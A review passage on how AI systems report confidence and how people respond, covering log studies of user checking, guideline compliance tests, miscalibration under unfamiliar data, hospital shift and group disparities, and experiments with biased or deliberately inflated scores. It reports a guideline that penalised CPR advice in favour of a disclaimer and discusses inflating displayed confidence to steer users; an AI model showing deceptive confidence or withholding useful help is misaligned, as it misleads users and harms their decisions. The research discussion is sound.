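The logs can't establish that hedges cause users to check answers, because the comparison includes no measure of how difficult each question was. It also has no measure of whether the answer was right, so it can't separate useful checks from wasted ones. The features of an answer predicted the user's next move poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.55. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it a little better, at 0.59.

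Users scrutinise answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Users made another check 22% of the time after checking an answer, but checked only 8% of the time after accepting one. Most of that difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the messages within each conversation, so it comes mainly from the person or the task. Averages over all users may therefore hide a minority who question most answers.

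"Accepting" is the least informative label. The logs don't include clicks on links or searches in other tabs, so they miss the online searches that people in Warren and colleagues' survey named among their most common checks. A user who verified an answer elsewhere before continuing therefore counts as having accepted it. The logs also leave out every answer that got no reply, whether the user believed it and closed the window or gave up in frustration.

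### Sources that users may not see

An answer can also signal confidence by appealing to an authority. Biswas and Lin found phrases such as "research shows" or "experts recommend" in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.3%. A small audit suggested that about a third of the phrase matches were false, which would reduce the 31.9% to around 21%.

The gap on users' screens may be much smaller, because the saved records of ChatGPT and Gemini have no field comparable to the ones that hold sources for Perplexity and Grok, so links that users saw may be missing. Even for Perplexity, 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no saved source. The figures reflect what an outside auditor can reconstruct, which for many answers is only a claim that evidence exists.

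A link that survived does not show that the linked page supports the claim. Answers with links drew about 1.7 times as many checks and 1.9 times as many challenges as answers without them. Links may have given users something to dispute, or models may have added them to contentious answers.

### Developers' published guidelines

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and these documents shape some of the wording in the logs. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow them. They wrote 20 prompts for each guideline with the help of GPT-4.1, collected the replies, and had each company's own model judge whether the replies complied. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

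The prompts deliberately included hard cases, so compliance in everyday use is probably higher. The companies have also replaced these models, and Google's document was a set of rules from a 2022 research project. Still, a published guideline is weak evidence of what a user will see.

A rule about admitting limits can penalize useful answers. Under one OpenAI guideline, a model was supposed to respond to situations of immediate danger with a disclaimer that it lacks expertise and only generic advice. Most models scored badly. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' reasons and found that the judges had marked replies down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The researchers blame the guideline's narrow wording.

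The required disclaimer would also be the same whether the model was nearly certain of the steps or guessing, because it depends on the topic rather than the particular answer. Most clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey wanted a much stricter rule for a prescribing agent, requiring a handover whenever its calibrated confidence is low. A written instruction that models follow about four times in five in tests could not guarantee this, so a developer would need to build the handover into the software around the model.

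## Tests of how reported states mislead

A prescribing agent that hands over every low-confidence case depends on its confidence score for safety. The score itself can be wrong, the screen can show more or less confidence than the model's results justify, and an explanation can give a reason that had nothing to do with the score.

### High confidence far from the training data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that an input eventually stays in a single region as it is scaled up. After that, each score changes at a constant rate, so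 the gaps between the scores usually keep growing.

Suppose a network gives crow, rook and jackdaw scores of 2t, t and 0 for an input at distance t from its training data. Softmax then gives crow a probability of 0.67 at a distance of 1, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10, although the input looks no more like a crow at 10 than at 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that confidence rises in this way almost everywhere far from the data.

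For images, they train the network to give low confidence on such inputs, and they report that this did not reduce its accuracy. The 2023 paper adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the training data. But pixel values have limits, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from that data, and many unfamiliar photographs look quite ordinary.

### Sharp pictures of unfamiliar things

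Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested the ordinary kind of unfamiliar photograph. They trained networks to name broad categories, such as "dog" or an order of animals, and left some kinds or species within each category out of the training data. The broad answer still exists for those, so an app like iNaturalist's that falls back on a larger group should be able to give it. These are the results for one network design, ResNet-50:

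| Images | Accuracy, familiar kinds | Accuracy, unfamiliar kinds | Confidence, familiar kinds | Confidence, unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| 26 categories of man-made object | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| 25 orders from iNaturalist | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

Su and colleagues then blurred and otherwise damaged pictures of familiar kinds until accuracy fell by the same amount. Confidence dropped by 17 points on average for the damaged pictures and by 10 for the unfamiliar kinds. A display based on these scores would therefore warn users more strongly about a blurred photograph, where they can already see the problem, than about a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar species.

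Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar kinds, helped only partly. On the iNaturalist images, it cut the calibration error for unfamiliar species from 19.3 to 8.3 points, while the error for familiar species fell to 1.4. Detecting unfamiliar images also worked poorly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, using a low top probability as the signal detected 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on the three larger tests and 6% on iNaturalist. A measure of distance in the network's hidden layer did slightly worse than chance.

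More varied training worked better. When Su and colleagues kept the number of images fixed but drew them from four kinds per category instead of one, the gap in calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar kinds fell from 31 to 23 points. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet cut the gap on the ImageNet categories from 19 to 13 points and raised the AUROC of the distance measure from 0.45 to 0.75. Many products start from such a network, so the table probably somewhat overstates the problem for them.

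### Scores that move to another hospital

A hospital that buys an image model usually gets one tuned on other hospitals' patients. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to find collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs in one collection of chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital. AUROCs fell from 0.91–0.94 to 0.81–0.86.

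They also fitted temperatures on 202 X-rays from the first collection. All the temperatures were below 1, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. At the second hospital, the average confidence of wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. This rise was inevitable, because with two possible outcomes a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. Calibration there hardly changed, so the extra confidence in wrong answers brought no benefit. A hospital should fit the temperature on its own labelled X-rays.

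Other tests under changed conditions gave similar results. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error rose steadily with the amount of image damage for every method tested. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), it found that calibration added after training fell short, while ensembles stayed better calibrated.

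Chatbots that accept images have a simpler fault, which is that their stated confidence barely varies. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that the models' average confidence in their leading diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and about the same on cases that dermatologists found hard. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss the difficult ones. (Another signal might do better, since stated and internal confidence often differ.)

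### Scores that fit some groups better than others

A model's stated ranges can be reliable on average but unreliable for one group of patients. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* tested models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with a range meant to contain the right dose 90% of the time. The ranges from an ensemble of five similar networks contained it less than 25% of the time. Those from a conformal method contained it 90% and 93% of the time overall. But they fell short of the 90% target for every ancestry label likely to include Black patients, by 20 to 30 percentage points for the smallest groups, even though the predicted doses were as accurate for Black patients as for others. A method that adapted the width of the range to each patient came closer to the target for these groups.

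A shared threshold can cause a similar problem. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models. The AUROC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 of them, but the rate of false alarms differed in all 117. In the median model, for every 100 X-rays without the condition, the worst-affected group had 21 more false alarms than the least affected group. Many models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the same threshold fell at a different point in each group's scores. Separate thresholds would narrow the difference, but the system would need to know each patient's race, which a hospital may have good reasons not to use.

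Reported confidence can also mislead for a particular group in a particular setting. In *From One Domain to Another*, classifiers tested on unfamiliar street scenes repeatedly labelled women as men and gave the wrong label a probability above 0.95.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared English with 16 African languages. On a set of exam questions, models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than their token probabilities in the African languages, but not in English. The cause is unclear, because the models were also less accurate in those languages. A confidence display tested only in English could still mislead a Yoruba speaker more than an English speaker.

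### Confidence that changes while the answer stays the same

A model's answer and its stated confidence can vary separately. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had chat models answer questions while playing people of different ages, races and genders. The role hardly affected their answers but changed their stated confidence. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3, for instance, stated lower confidence when playing female roles.

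Reported states can change as a side effect of a prompt, but a person with access to a system could also change them deliberately without changing any answers, so a test of accuracy would not reveal it. The best protection is to regularly compare the labels users see with the outcomes on new cases. Someone who does not profit from making the product look confident should do the comparison.

### What people do with a false score

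Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice a biased confidence score. Participants said which of three American cities a photograph showed, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged 30 more without learning whether their answers were right.

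A second experiment added feedback during practice and a statement about whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Each experiment had 126 participants, 42 for each level of confidence.

| Average confidence shown | Noticed the bias | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no warning | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70%, no warning | – | 57% | 11.9 |
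| 80%, no warning | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60%, warning and feedback | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70%, statement and feedback | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80%, warning and feedback | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

Without a warning, most people thought the biased confidence scores were about right. When the scores were off by ten points in either direction, people gained around five points less accuracy than they could have. Overconfident scores made people adopt more wrong advice, and underconfident scores made them reject more right advice.

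The warnings raised the share of people who recognised the bias to about three-quarters, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. People who learned that the AI was overconfident lost trust in its answers, even though these were as good as before, and followed its advice less often than people with a well-calibrated AI.

The wording of the overconfidence warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one, so people may have corrected too much. A more precise warning might be that "80%" here means about 70%. A designer who knows this could show 70% instead, which is better than any warning.

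### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct for a biased confidence score if they find out quickly whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's confidence in its answers, asked them to judge whether each answer was correct, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. Between the first ten and the last ten trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with overconfident scores and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones. With reversed scores, where high confidence meant a probable error, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

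The task was much easier than real use. The scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped, giving an AUROC of about 0.998, while many signals in current models have an AUROC closer to 0.7. Real users also seldom get such feedback.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss hard two-option questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people learned the truth after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no reliable difference between them. The experiment varied the chatbot's accuracy, not its displayed confidence, but a user who can't recognise an assistant that is always wrong is unlikely to notice a confidence score that is ten points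 too high.

### Trust after confident errors

Feedback can also leave people too cautious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from an AI, each with its confidence score. For each answer, people bet up to 10 cents on whether it was right, then learned the result. One group saw scores that tracked correctness throughout. For another group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had confidence scores between 70% and 100%.

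After those five confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Their bets did not recover over the remaining 45 questions. Five underconfident right answers did less damage. Expected winnings per question were 5.2 cents without any misleading scores, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors.

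In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, one error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three or more did. In the last third of the session, people who had seen five errors were again judging whether the AI was right almost as accurately as people who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). Confident errors in mathematics or trivia also lowered bets on the other subject, by about half as much.

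The sessions lasted about seven minutes, so "did not recover" means within minutes. The scores in the trouble-free group were not strictly calibrated. Under the researchers' method for generating them, they averaged about 57%, while 70% of the answers were right. People lost trust in a signal that was slightly underconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

On this evidence, no display can repair the harm from a confident error. A designer can make such errors rarer by setting a strict threshold for "confident". Underconfident answers did less harm, so it is safer to set the threshold slightly too strict than slightly too loose.

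### Deliberately adjusted scores

If people misuse accurate scores, a designer might do better to show inaccurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, make this argument and tested it. They recorded thousands of decisions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, and found that people changed their response to advice only about half the time. They fitted a model of this behaviour and searched for the adjustment that would make people's final answers most accurate:

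shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

Here A is the original confidence as log odds, and the search finds the values of α and β. If both were 1, for example, a confidence of 50% would become 73%, 70% would become 86% and 90% would become 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

New participants in the United States improved their accuracy more with the inflated scores than with the original ones on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was statistically significant across both countries.

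The inflated scores probably helped because the advice was right about 90% of the paintings, while people alone were right about 64%. Anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their accuracy. The same inflation would worsen the decisions of a doctor who judges the cases better than the model does.

The dishonesty can also harm users. Suppose checking an answer about a drug counts as a harm of 1 and a mistake counts as a harm of 10, so that a user should accept an answer without checking only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The adjustment in the example shows an 80% answer as 92%, so the user accepts it and suffers an average harm of 2 instead of the 1 from checking. The designer has made a decision that depended on how bad each outcome is for the user, and the user can't tell that this has happened.

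Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their adjusted advice can mislead people, and say the method is unsuitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company with an interest in the outcome could use such adjustments to steer people into choices that harm them. The benefit may not last, because people who get feedback learn to discount inflated scores. People's own confidence can also move closer to the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), this often made people too sure of themselves, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions.

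Scores can be adapted to people more honestly, so that every number shown is still a true frequency. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that a score should be accurate at each level of the user's confidence as well as on average. For example, when the system shows 70%, it should be right 70% of the time both when the user felt sure and when the user felt unsure.

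Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested whether an AI's confidence scores are more useful when they fit with people's own beliefs. In their experiment, 703 people guessed the colour of a card after seeing part of the pile. All the original scores were calibrated, but some fitted badly with what the visible cards led people to believe. Where people's first guess was poor, they ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups whose scores fitted well with those beliefs. Adjusting the badly fitting scores gained only about 2 points. The adjustment requires asking users how sure they are before every answer, but it doesn't require deceiving them.

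### True reasons and plausible ones

A system might report "low confidence because the beak is hidden". Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the output. A designer can test this explanation by comparing the confidence scores when the beak is covered and when it is visible. If the score stays the same, the hidden beak was not the reason, even if the explanation sounds sensible.

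Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, propose a different standard. An explanation succeeds if the user's resulting picture of the system is *coherent*, meaning that further observations don't contradict it. They point out that an explanation probably can't be both completely faithful and readable by people, and that people accept explanations from each other without proof that they are correct. The standard is reasonable when users can try many variations, but weak when they see only one answer, because a single case rarely contradicts the picture they have formed.

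Language models produce such stories easily. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, one model diagnosed its own error extensively and specifically. Its detailed self-criticism did not indicate good judgement, because the same model was the least accurate and most confident when tested without knowing the test's purpose.

A reason can raise trust in right and wrong answers alike. If a model attaches a convincing reason to 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, users can't tell from the presence of a reason which kind they are reading. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong AI answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the model's confidence only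 weakly predicted whether people switched answers, and its influence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

The best remedy is to give a reason that the user can check against something outside the model, such as a linked document or a visible feature of the bird. Designers should also measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers with the reason than without it, because a higher overall acceptance rate doesn't show that the reason helps.

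### "Confused" and "I'm not sure"

Describing a network's score with a word for a state of mind, such as "confident", implicitly explains the score. Jacovi and colleagues review evidence that people readily attribute minds to things that act. In a 1944 experiment, people described simple moving shapes as if they were human. In a 2021 study, both computer science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to an AI based on its explanations, more so when the explanations were in ordinary language.

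Words like "confident", "uncertain" and "confused" are useful shorthand. "Confused between crow and rook" is easier to act on than "two classes share 95% of the probability and neither leads". Kim and colleagues found that readers respond to "I'm not sure". Jacovi and colleagues argue that thinking of an AI as having mental states can help people predict its behaviour, whether or not doing so is philosophically correct.

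The argument against words like "confused" is that they lead users to expect a network to behave like a person in that state, and many of those expectations are false. A confused person usually notices, slows down and asks questions, but the language models in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game seldom produced questions, even when they were often wrong. A person who doesn't seem confused has probably recognised the bird, but Su and colleagues' networks were almost as confident about species absent from their training data. Users may also judge the system's character, as Li and colleagues suggest people do when they see an overconfident AI as arrogant and an underconfident one as unskilled. That would explain why distrust of the scores spread to the answers.

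The stronger objection is to the first person, because "I'm not sure" implies that the system has examined its own state and found doubt, when the phrase may only be a habit of wording. "Confused between" is easier to defend if the label names the alternatives and refers to the evidence. "This photo fits crow and rook about equally well, and it may be neither" gives the useful information without implying that the system has a mind.

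### A check before release

A designer can test whether each label is true, whatever its wording. For example, an imaginary app might suggest diagnoses from photographs of skin rashes, with a help page promising that answers marked "confident" are right at least 90% of the time.

1. Collect cases with known answers that played no part in training the model or setting its thresholds.
2. Include unfamiliar inputs on purpose, such as photographs from a new clinic and rarer forms of known conditions.
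3. Record which group each user belongs to, here by lighter or darker skin.
4. Run the finished app and save the label that users would see.
5. Count the right answers under each label, separately for every combination of input and group.

These might be the results for "confident":

| Inputs | Skin | Answers marked "confident" | Right | Accuracy | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
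| Familiar | Lighter | 400 | 376 | 94% | 91–96% |
| Familiar | Darker | 100 | 88 | 88% | 80–93% |
| Unfamiliar | Lighter | 80 | 64 | 80% | 70–87% |
| Unfamiliar | Darker | 20 | 13 | 65% | 43–82% |
| All | All | 600 | 541 | 90% | 88–92% |

Only the first row clearly meets the promised 90% accuracy, although the last row appears to. The range for familiar photographs of darker skin includes 90%, so the designer needs more cases to tell. Both rows of unfamiliar photographs fail because their entire ranges are below 90%. To measure an accuracy near 90% to within three percentage points, the designer needs about 380 confident answers in each row.

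The other labels need different tests. When the label is "confused between" two conditions, one of them should be right at the promised rate, and each should be right fairly often. If the first one is right nine times in ten, the label should have been "confident". A label for unfamiliar inputs should appear much more often on the unfamiliar photographs than on the familiar ones. For a display with percentages, the designer can subtract accuracy from average confidence in each row. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) did this for groups defined by ethnicity and education, using a model that was not a neural network, and found overconfidence of 2 to 12 percentage points.

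The designer should also count how often each label appears. *MedJev* (2026), a paper on a medical image model, reports an accuracy of 62% overall and 93% on the most confident 14% of cases. A "confident" label for those cases would be accurate, but the other 86%, where the model is right about 57% of the time, would still need a clinician.

If a row fails, the designer can raise the threshold, collect more training images of that kind, or remove the label. Removing it only for unfamiliar photographs requires a detector that recognises them, and the simple detectors in Su and colleagues' tests missed most of them. The designer has to test a new threshold on fresh cases, because a threshold chosen to pass on the old cases will perform better on those than on others. The designer also has to repeat the whole check for each new version of the model.
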